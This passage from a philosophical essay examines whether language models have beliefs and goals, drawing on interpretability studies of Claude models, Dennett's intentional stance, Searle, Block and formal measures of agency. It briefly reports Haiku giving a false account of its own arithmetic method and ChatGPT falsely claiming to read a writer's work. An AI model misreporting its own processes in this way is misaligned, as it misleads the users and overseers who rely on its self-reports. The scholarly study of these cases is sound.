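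The addition-table feature was also active in text that contains no sums. In one case, the model was completing a citation to the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. The feature for "ending in 6 plus ending in 9" was active there, and when the researchers replaced it with the one for "ending in 9 plus ending in 9", the model wrote 1998. This is the sort of evidence Millikan's argument needs, because the part does the same job in settings that have little else in common.

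Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the features for this longer prompt and found the same ones active as before. They suggest that the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying the 1. Nobody could have caught the false explanation by reading the conversation, because the answer was right and the method Haiku described works.

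### Words that a model is ready to say

If a model can use a method that it does not report, which of its internal states can it report? Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for an answer in larger and more recent models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures which words the numbers at a given layer would make the model more likely to say, either at once or later. Let h be the list of numbers at some layer and h′ the list at the last layer, from which the model picks its next token. The researchers calculated

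J = average of ∂h′/∂h

over a thousand prompts and many positions in each. J records how much a small change in each number at the earlier layer changes each number at the last one. Multiplying h by J, and then treating the result as if it came from the last layer, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging matters because it picks out what a state generally disposes the model to say, as opposed to what it happens to make it say in one sentence.

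When a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the component of the model's state that corresponds to "spider" with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On fifty factual prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70 percent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

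Swapping the answers directly took effect later in the network than swapping the spider component, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the spider component merely contained a trace of "8", so that swapping it supplied the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The components that the lens finds never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal states, but the model's answers depend heavily on them. The researchers built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each into the part that the lens can detect and the rest. Swapping the detectable part changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the rest, which was much larger, did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers kept the detectable part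 from changing as a result.

Other tasks do not depend on these components. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" component with the "French" one.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
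| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether another language interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. The model needs the component to report the language or reason about it, but not to continue writing. Similarly, removing the ten strongest components at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, while the model could still classify the sentiment of a text about as well as before.

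Gurnee and colleagues call this set of components a workspace, after global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's main developers, mention in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), that the Anthropic team revised its report partly in response to their questions.

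The evidence for broad availability is weaker than the evidence for the spider. The researchers tested whether the same swap would work across several questions, for example by replacing France with China on prompts about the country's capital and language. They got the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The lens also identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token.

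These findings suggest why Haiku 3.5 gave a false account of its arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the intermediate results 21 and then 42. A model may be able to report such results but not how it reached each one, much as people can say that 6 and 9 make 15 but not how they recalled it. This is only a guess, since Haiku 3.5 is an older and smaller model than Opus 4.5.

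### What makes a mechanistic explanation good

People who favour this approach claim that it reveals causes, can be proved wrong by experiments, and can expose a false self-report. The addition example supports all three claims, at least for one small task. It also shows why matching a model's answers is not enough. The schoolroom method predicts the answer 95 as well as the parallel paths do, just as the two relay circuits in the previous section behaved the same from outside. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own, layer by layer. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is only behaviourally faithful.

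Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to be about the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable. They place such explanations at the middle of the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels. The top level states what a system computes and why, in this case the sum of two numbers. The bottom level describes how the system physically runs, which for a neural network means multiplying large tables of numbers on a chip, and engineers understand this thoroughly. The middle level gives the algorithm and how the system represents its data, which researchers had to discover.

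In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) draw on a tradition in the philosophy of biology that defines a mechanism as a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. A good account of a mechanism tells people how to change the phenomenon as well as how to predict it. They think that the field undervalues evidence from behaviour, such as odd cases and patterns of error, which can suggest which algorithm to look for. They also point out that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for what the pattern represents. In the addition example, the pattern is a unit in the imitation network, and it represents something like "ending in 6 plus ending in 9". The journal citation shows that the pattern is not confined to written sums, which is evidence about what it represents.

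Researchers disagree about whether there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. When they train a larger set of features, they often find that one feature splits into several finer ones, and they have no principled way to choose between the results. Many see this as a sign that they have not yet found the true parts. Williams and colleagues doubt that a unique set exists. A biologist can study a cell or an organ without deciding which is more real, and in their view the best way to divide a network depends on the goal, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that every model has a single ideal explanation in terms of its own internal structure, against which people can judge all others.

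Williams and colleagues have the stronger argument about the size of the parts. In the teleological stance, functions depend on the purposes of whoever assigns them, so one researcher can treat the last-digit path as a single part and another can divide it into twenty. But this freedom has limits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right to insist that an explanation must match something in the network, and no choice of parts would make it true that Haiku got 95 by the method taught in school.

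Explaining a network by its parts also assumes that people can understand the algorithms that let neural networks deal with new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture and say that the project is intractable without it. The addition paths are encouraging because they are simple enough to fit in a small table, but Lindsey and colleagues got no satisfying insight for three-quarters of prompts. Better tools may explain many of these, since the present ones leave out attention, for example. But some of what a network does may have no description that is both accurate enough to match its steps and short enough for anyone to follow.

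## The case for the intentional stance: explaining a system by its beliefs and goals

People can describe a network briefly by what it believes and wants, even when no description of its computation is short enough to follow. Such a description omits nearly everything that happens inside the network and will sometimes lead to wrong predictions. Dennett defends such descriptions by arguing that their success needs explaining. If a few words about someone's beliefs predict much of what they do, those words presumably describe something real.

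### The Martians who miss a pattern

In *True Believers*, Dennett answers an objection that he credits to the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In the objection, Martians far more intelligent than we are can predict human behaviour from physics alone. They see the brokers and buildings on Wall Street as swarms of particles, and they calculate days ahead what ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing share prices. They do this without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. People would then seem to be believers only from the point of view of creatures that can't do these calculations.

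Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords vibrate. But he, or any other broker, could have placed the order with countless other movements and had the same effect on the market. The Martians do not see that these movements are interchangeable. Dennett compares them to someone who hasn't understood an engine because they haven't realised that various devices could fit the spark plug's socket and do its job.

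He then imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and says, in effect, "You're coming home within the hour with the boss? Pick up some wine, and drive carefully." The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating many details, including that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision.

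Dennett himself points out a flaw in the story. A Martian who bets against a human already treats that human as having beliefs. He takes this to show that no being that observes, predicts and communicates can avoid the intentional stance entirely, because it must take that stance at least toward itself.

A Martian might still find the pattern without calling it belief, by sorting movements according to whether they end in a purchase of 500 shares. Dennett can accept this, because he holds that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if people can reliably predict its behaviour from the intentional stance, and that being a believer means nothing more than this. This is a stronger claim than he made in 1971, when he left open whether intentional systems really have beliefs.

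The bolder claim needs a restriction, or everything would count as a believer. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because this description teaches us nothing, since we already knew that it would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

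### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a more exact test. A pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the data, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett counts data with no shorter description as random. Dennett's example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture looks like a row of black bars, with random errors in some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers, so its pattern is real if some description takes fewer.

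A small calculation shows how much error a pattern can survive. Suppose that stating the rule for the bars takes 50 bits, and that a proportion p of the dots have the wrong colour, scattered at random. The most efficient code for the errors needs about H(p) bits per dot, so the whole description has the length

L = 50 + 900 · H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Dots with the wrong colour | Length of the description | Saving on 900 bits |
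|---|---|---|
| 1% | 123 bits | 777 |
| 10% | 472 bits | 428 |
| 25% | 780 bits | 120 |
| 50% | 950 bits | none |

Mentioning the bars still shortens the description of the picture when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but when half are wrong, it makes the description longer than the picture itself. Half the dots were wrong in one of Dennett's frames, and he had to ask readers to take his word that the same program had printed it as the others.

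People who explain behavior by beliefs rarely list the errors in the pattern they describe, much as someone might call a noisy pattern of dots "bars, more or less". Dennett illustrates the advantage with two gamblers who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones dismisses as noise, so he makes fewer errors, but each prediction takes him much more work. Both can get rich, and neither has the one true pattern. Dennett contrasts these patterns with the ones astrologers claim to see in human affairs, which he says people have got rich by selling but never by betting on.

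### Gliders

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, takes place on a grid whose cells are either on or off. Time advances in ticks. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off. The table follows one small arrangement through four ticks.

| Tick | Cells that are on (row, column) |
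|---|---|
| 0 | (1,2) (2,3) (3,1) (3,2) (3,3) |
| 1 | (2,1) (2,3) (3,2) (3,3) (4,2) |
| 2 | (2,3) (3,1) (3,3) (4,2) (4,3) |
| 3 | (2,2) (3,3) (3,4) (4,2) (4,3) |
| 4 | (2,3) (3,4) (4,2) (4,3) (4,4) |

In Conway's Game of Life, a glider is a shape that reappears every four ticks, one row lower and one column to the right, although no cell moves. Calculating its position after 400 ticks cell by cell on a 200 by 200 grid means applying the rule 16 million times. Someone who treats the glider as a single object can just add 100 to each row and column number. This shortcut is riskier because another shape may be in the way. For example, a shape called an eater destroys a glider in four ticks. Predictions about gliders therefore hold only if nothing interferes, while the rule for cells has no exceptions.

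Mathematicians have proved that a universal computer can be built in the Game of Life out of gliders and similar pieces. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing version would take about 10¹³ cells, which at a millimetre each would fill a screen three kilometres across. Such a machine could play chess against itself. Predicting its next move physically would mean tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who knew how to read the cells as symbols could work through the program instead, and someone who could read the symbols as chess moves could just look for a good move. The last method is far quicker, but it fails if the program plays badly or if stray debris hits the machine.

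Every cell in this world is visible on the screen, and a single rule governs them all. An observer who takes the intentional stance toward the chess player is therefore not making up for missing information, whereas Ashby's observer was when she spoke of the box's memory.

### Between realism and convenient fiction

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but engineers successfully use it in calculations to design bridges. He contrasts it with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He thinks beliefs deserve the same respect as centres of gravity because they too help people describe real forces and regularities.

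He calls his position mild realism and places it in the middle of five.

| Philosopher | What beliefs are |
|---|---|
| Jerry Fodor | Structures in the brain, written in an inner language |
| Donald Davidson | Real states that people can describe in different but equivalent ways, as with Fahrenheit and Celsius |
| Dennett | Real patterns in behaviour, which two conflicting descriptions may capture equally well |
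| Richard Rorty | Patterns that exist only in the eyes of the people who see them |
| Paul Churchland | Nothing real, and neuroscience will replace talk of them |

Fodor expects the pattern in behaviour to come from a similar but more orderly pattern in the head. In *True Believers*, Dennett thought some loose version of this idea would prove correct, but he insisted that it was a separate claim that needed its own evidence. By 1991 he favoured another explanation, in which many disorderly brain processes together produce roughly orderly behaviour, and the pattern's apparent precision comes from the words people use to report it.

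Such patterns can still be causes. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people in New York understand it. Changing the colour of the letters would make less difference. The best way to predict the crowd is to ask what the sign makes people believe. Dennett sees no reason not to call something that makes such a difference a cause.

Dennett's view is hardest to accept when two interpretations of a person disagree. Suppose Brown and Jones use different schemes to interpret a woman called Ella, and both schemes predict her equally well over the years. Brown's implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's that she will not. If she does, Jones may write off the failure as noise, as Brown did when he expected her to order steak and she ordered lobster. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which scheme gave her real beliefs. Few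 people would say this about someone they knew, but it follows from mild realism, which ties belief to predictive success and provides no other basis for choosing between equally successful schemes.

According to Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, Churchland has a reason to reject this trade-off altogether. Matter contains no errors, so noise belongs only to descriptions, and a complete science should not tolerate any. Champagne answers that no science meets this standard. Astronomers use Newton's laws, which compress the recorded positions of the planets and leave out many details, instead of storing every position. He also quotes a stricter test from the philosopher Don Ross, under which a pattern must let us track some aspect of the world that we could not track without it. The broker's purchase passes, because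 the Martians never pick it out with their physics. Noise is therefore no reason to stop explaining behavior by beliefs, though neuroscience could still discover a pattern that is as easy to use and gives predictions with fewer errors. Dennett thought that possible and invited anyone who expected it to discuss the odds.

### The case for applying it to language models

Users often get a better answer from a language model by telling it what they would tell a human assistant, such as who will read the answer and what that reader already knows. Knowing how many layers the model has, or that it runs on graphics cards, hardly helps. Defenders of the intentional stance conclude that it explains language models better than the other stances do, at least for people who use them. Researchers can also use the stance to devise experiments. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*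 describes how some researchers attribute everyday mental states to models in order to predict and steer them, as people do with one another.

The argument is sound within limits, but a system's design sometimes explains its behavior better than its beliefs and goals do. For example, chatbots used to miscount letters partly because they process text as tokens, and nothing about their beliefs or goals would have led anyone to expect this. An explanation in terms of beliefs and goals can also be useful without showing that the system has them. Dennett tells of an electrician who protected a water pump on the principle that lightning wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. The advice worked, but nobody concludes from this that lightning has desires.

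In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) sets a stricter test than whether the intentional stance is useful. If we cannot adequately explain what a system does without treating it as an agent, meaning something that pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires, List takes this as evidence that it really is one. Dennett often defines agency by the success of the intentional stance, which makes agency seem to depend on the observer. For List, that success is only an indicator of agency, just as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. Physicists similarly infer that gravity exists from how much it explains.

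List argues that describing an AI system as running an algorithm does not rule out describing it as having goals. This is a reply to the objection that such a system is really just running an algorithm and only behaves as if it had goals. A computer is a physical object with electricity flowing through it, but it also runs software, and no software engineer could work without that second description. Similarly, people can be described both as collections of cells and as agents who vote.

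The intentional description can even be the better causal explanation. List calls a state the difference-making cause of an action if the action would not have happened without the state, and would have happened in similar circumstances with it. Suppose a self-driving car fails to stop at a junction because it represents the road as clear. It would have stopped if it had represented an approaching lorry, and in different light it would still have driven on if it represented the road as clear. The exact numbers in its circuits meet List's definition less easily, because in different light they would have been different and the car would still have driven on.

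The strength of this evidence depends on what "cannot explain without" means. Nozick's Martians could predict everything without mentioning agents, so List must mean that their explanation would be missing something, as Dennett argued. The evidence can also weaken when researchers find a better explanation. Their account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59 describes two paths in the model and explains more than "it wanted the right answer". List's version has the advantage that such discoveries can count against agency, whereas on Dennett's definition only a failure of prediction could.

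Other philosophers keep Dennett's stronger claim. Interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They use it to solve a puzzle about models that seem to coin a new name for something and then refer to it. A mere copying technology could not easily do this, but a system with intentions could. They stress that interpretationism does not require consciousness or intelligence, and that even very simple creatures may qualify. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for two things, inner representations and dispositions to act. The second is harder to establish, because a model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes. List grants that instability of this kind would count against belief, and he treats the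 matter as largely empirical. (Others have tried to replace the judgement that an explanation works "well" with formal measures of agency.)

### Irrational believers

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in the early 1980s that Dennett's account relies far too much on rationality. In a paper reprinted as Stich (2011), *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, he complains of an "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality". If ascribing beliefs means working out what a rational agent ought to believe, the method should fail for anyone who reasons badly. Yet we routinely say that people hold inconsistent beliefs or draw silly conclusions.

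In an example from the exchange between the two men, a boy at a lemonade stand charges 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and gives back 11 cents instead of 13. No rational agent who knew the price and the value of the coin would have done this, but we still think of the boy as having beliefs. We expect him to be surprised when we point out the mistake.

Dennett's recipe allows for some error, because it only starts from perfect rationality and a false belief usually rests on many true ones. *True Believers* gives the example of a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool, but rightly believes that he is in a bar and that the stool is less than a yard away. Similarly, the boy knows what a quarter is and wants to give the right change. But if someone asks which belief led him to give 11 cents, Dennett would say there may be no answer. In cases of confusion or self-deception,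 the intentional stance gives no stable interpretation, and Dennett thinks there is no hidden fact about what the person believes. Explaining the slip in the boy's arithmetic calls for the design stance.

Dennett later studied such failures in *The evolution of misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009), which separates false beliefs that result from a breakdown, such as delusions, from those that a working mind ordinarily forms, for instance from incomplete information. That distinction helps with the boy's case, but it does not fully answer Stich, who thinks we could keep the idea of an intentional system and drop the idealised rationality. Language models make his proposal attractive because their mistakes are often unlike those of a tired or misinformed person. Someone who predicts a model's behaviour from its typical errors will do better than someone who starts from what it ought to think.

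### Answers from a lookup table

Stich also points out that an intentional description implies little about a system's internal processes. He recalls Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that behave like a woman named Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally's program produces the same behavior by a quite different strategy. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs.

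In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case in which programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as well as its programmers, and an observer could predict its behavior from the intentional stance. Block thought the machine obviously had no more intelligence than a toaster, since the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

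One reply is that nobody could build such a machine, because the number of possible conversations explodes. Suppose that at each of twenty turns a person could type any of a thousand sensible sentences. The table would then need an entry for each of

1000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰

conversations, about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Any system that fits in a room and still converses well must therefore be organised in some more economical way. In *True Believers*, Dennett reasons in a similar way about the brain, though not in answer to Block. The brain is finite but can go on learning new behaviour and new words, so it must have some economical way of representing things. The same reasoning applies to language models. A trillion weights take up a few terabytes, so a model cannot have stored its side of every conversation, although it may have memorised some passages.

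This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that a chatbot works like Block's machine, but a poorer one to Block, who was asking what intelligence is and needed only a machine that was possible in principle. If somebody built Block's lookup table, Dennett's definition would count it as having beliefs, which most people would call the wrong result. List's weaker version avoids this problem by treating fluent conversation as strong evidence of agency, which the discovery of the table would outweigh.

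### Borrowed meaning

The American philosopher John Searle raised a different worry in 1980. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside might take his replies for those of a native speaker, but he would understand none of them. He argued that a computer is in the same position. Its symbols, like the words on a shopping list, have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas a person's thoughts have a meaning of their own.

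Dennett denies that there is a sharp line between borrowed and original meaning. He starts with a thermostat, one state of which seems to mean that the room is too cold. Connected to other equipment, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagines a thermostat that can also see people shivering, hear complaints, work out that it must be in a cold place if it is in Winnipeg in December, and buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do unchanged. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which this change happens. Human beliefs also depend on connections to the world. Your belief about a boiler concerns the one in your cellar because you have dealings with that boiler and not with an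 identical one elsewhere.

Searle would object that adding cameras to the thermostat only gives it more symbols to manipulate. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more than having the right connections and dispositions, and the thermostat example cannot settle that.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a worry similar to Searle's in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. An interpretationist will dispute the second premise, because the intentional stance is supposed to be how we decide whether models have intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* challenges the conclusion, arguing that a model's outputs can have meaning and truth-value derivatively, even if its use of names does not continue the chains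 of human communication behind those names.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses an exchange in which ChatGPT confidently assured a writer named Guinzburg that it was reading her work, when it was not retrieving her texts. To say that it told her something false, we have to assume that its sentences meant what they appeared to mean, which is a practical reason to grant its outputs some meaning. The case also counts against taking the intentional stance too generously, because anyone who credited ChatGPT with knowledge of how it worked would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

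### Where the content of an AI system comes from

If the meaning of a system's states depends partly on the system's connections to the world, nobody can work out that meaning from its internal structure alone. Cappelen and Dever (2021) develop this view for AI in *Making AI Intelligible*. Their example is Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what the number means, and the bank tells her that it represents her creditworthiness. She then asks what makes it mean that.

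The bank shows her a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. The network takes some 100,000 numbers about her as input and outputs one number. Nothing in the diagram relates to credit. The bank then explains that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor, and adjusted the weights until its scores came close to the assessors'. The same initial program could have learned to guess people's political affiliation or favourite films if it had been trained on different data.

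Cappelen and Dever conclude that the content of an AI system's states depends on facts outside it, including its causal history. Philosophers call this view externalism, and many accept it for human language. On Saul Kripke's account, a name refers to a particular person because a chain of uses leads back to when somebody gave that person the name, so a speaker can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him. Cappelen and Dever think that existing externalist theories fit human beings too closely, since SmartCredit never learned a language from parents. They therefore try to state the theories in a more general form that could also apply to machines.

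Their proposal weakens Searle's contrast, because human words too would get their meaning from history and from other people. It does not show that SmartCredit believes anything about Lucie, since a thermometer's reading is about the temperature and few would call the thermometer a believer. But it does limit what researchers can learn from a network's internals alone. They might find a unit that was active when SmartCredit assessed Lucie and show that it lowered her score. To establish that the unit stands for late payments, they would also have to look outside the network at the customers whose records activate the unit and the cases used to train the network.

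## Mathematical tests for when a system is best described as an agent

Dennett, List and the interpretationists all rely on someone's judgement that beliefs and goals explain a system's behaviour well. Since 2018, several research groups have tried to replace that judgement with a calculation. Most of their examples involve something moving on a grid, where a researcher can write down competing explanations of its path and work out which predicts the path best.

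### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description. A device description states directly what the system does in response to each input. An agent description states a goal, and the observer works out which actions would best achieve it. The paper leaves the design stance aside, and its device descriptions are closer to Ashby's tables of inputs and outputs than to an account of working parts.

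Whether it is better to describe a system as a device or as an agent depends on the system. Physics describes a falling stone more simply, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground still leaves its parabolic path to be explained. For a thermostat, the device description ("start heating when it is too cold") and the agent description ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is simpler to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the huge list of weights needed to describe the network as a device.

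To compare the two, Orseau and his co-authors use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Every hypothesis about the system gives some probability to the moves it actually made. The average of these probabilities over all the agent hypotheses, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand, is M(agent), and M(device) is the same average for devices. If the observer starts with even odds, then

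P(agent | moves) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

They tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent hypothesis holds that the triangle wants a particular balloon and usually chooses a best move. Each device hypothesis is a rule that picks the next move based on the last move and the kind of square in front, and there are more than 10¹⁴ such rules. The table gives −ln M for several paths, where a lower number means a better description.

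| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then away to another | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path, if agents may change their goal | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout path is even stronger evidence, because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. The triangle that changes course makes identical moves in both rows, but it looks like a device if every agent must keep one goal throughout, and like an agent if the observer allows the goal to change.

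### Goal or habit?

An invented example shows what such a calculation can and cannot distinguish. A system stands in a large open field with four distant targets, one on each side. At each step it moves up, down, left or right. Under each of four agent hypotheses, the system wants a different target. Under each of four device hypotheses, it has a habit of moving in a different direction. All eight hypotheses are equally likely at the start. Each assigns a probability of 0.9 to the move toward the target or in the habitual direction, and 1/30 to each of the other three moves.

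The system takes five steps to the right. One agent hypothesis and one habit fit this well, and the others contribute almost nothing:

M(agent) ≈ M(device) ≈ ¼ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.15

The probability that the system is an agent is still one half. More steps to the right would not change it, as long as the system does not reach the target.

The experimenter then moves the right-hand target above the system, and the system's next five steps go up. The hypothesis that the system wants that target fits all ten steps, while the two best habits, "always move right" and "always move up", each fit only five.

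M(agent) ≈ ¼ × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.087

M(device) ≈ 2 × ¼ × 0.9⁵ × (1/30)⁵ ≈ 0.000000012

The agent description is now favored by about 7 million to 1. If the system had kept going right, the habit description would have been favored by about 14 million to 1. A single intervention distinguished the goal from the habit, which no amount of watching could have done.

The agent's lead is so large partly because the alternatives are weak, though. Suppose the observer also considers devices with a fixed response to each of the target's four possible directions. There are 4⁴ = 256 such response tables, including the four habits. If all are equally likely, a quarter of them fit the first five steps, so agent and device tie as before. One in sixteen fits all ten steps, so the agent's lead is only 4 to 1. If the experimenter also places the target on the two remaining sides, and the system follows it each time,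 the lead grows to 64 to 1. It cannot grow further, because one of the 256 tables always gives the same move as the agent.

### Changing what actions do

The experimenter can also reverse the controls, so that the command for "up" moves the system down. A system that only follows the table would keep giving the command for "up" and move away from its target, while an agent that knew about the change would give the opposite command.

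*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's method might count the rock as an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does. They add that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, no description of its behaviour is much shorter than the behaviour itself.

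Their own example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice, so it moves in the direction it chose with probability p and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
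|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about each change, will go right in the first case and left in the other two. If it goes right in all three, it isn't an agent by this definition.

Such experiments can also separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese.

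The definition excludes some systems that people readily describe in terms of goals. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep turning on the heater in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts to changes in what actions do, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it no longer learns. This fits Millikan's view that a system's apparent rationality depends on the history that produced it. Language models are a less clear case, because their weights usually stay fixed after training but they may still act differently when a prompt describes a change in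 the world.

Kenton and colleagues use their method to question an earlier safety argument about recommender systems, which choose what content to show people. The argument was that a system designed to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if engineers built that model from records of past clicks, a change in how people react to content would alter the model's predictions and therefore the system's recommendations. The system would then be adapting to how its content influences people, which the design was meant to prevent.

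### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object to this definition in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, although two of them helped develop it. Under the definition, whether the mouse counts as an agent depends on whether the modeller represents settings such as p and q as separate variables, and they see no principled rule for when to do so. They also prefer to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They measure it by how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a goal than by guessing at random.

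To turn a goal into a prediction, they assume that the system chooses better actions more often, but otherwise as randomly as possible. For a single decision, this gives

P(action) = exp(β × U(action)) / Σ exp(β × U)

where U is how much an action can be expected to serve the goal, and the sum runs over all available actions. The number β represents competence. At 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the system chooses the best action more and more reliably. The researchers pick the β that predicts the actual behaviour best, and then calculate

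MEG = average of [ln P(action taken) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. If there are several decisions, their contributions add up.

Take another mouse, which can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Let U be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is ln 2, which gives exactly the right probability of 0.8, and so

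MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, with a negative β, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as reliably.

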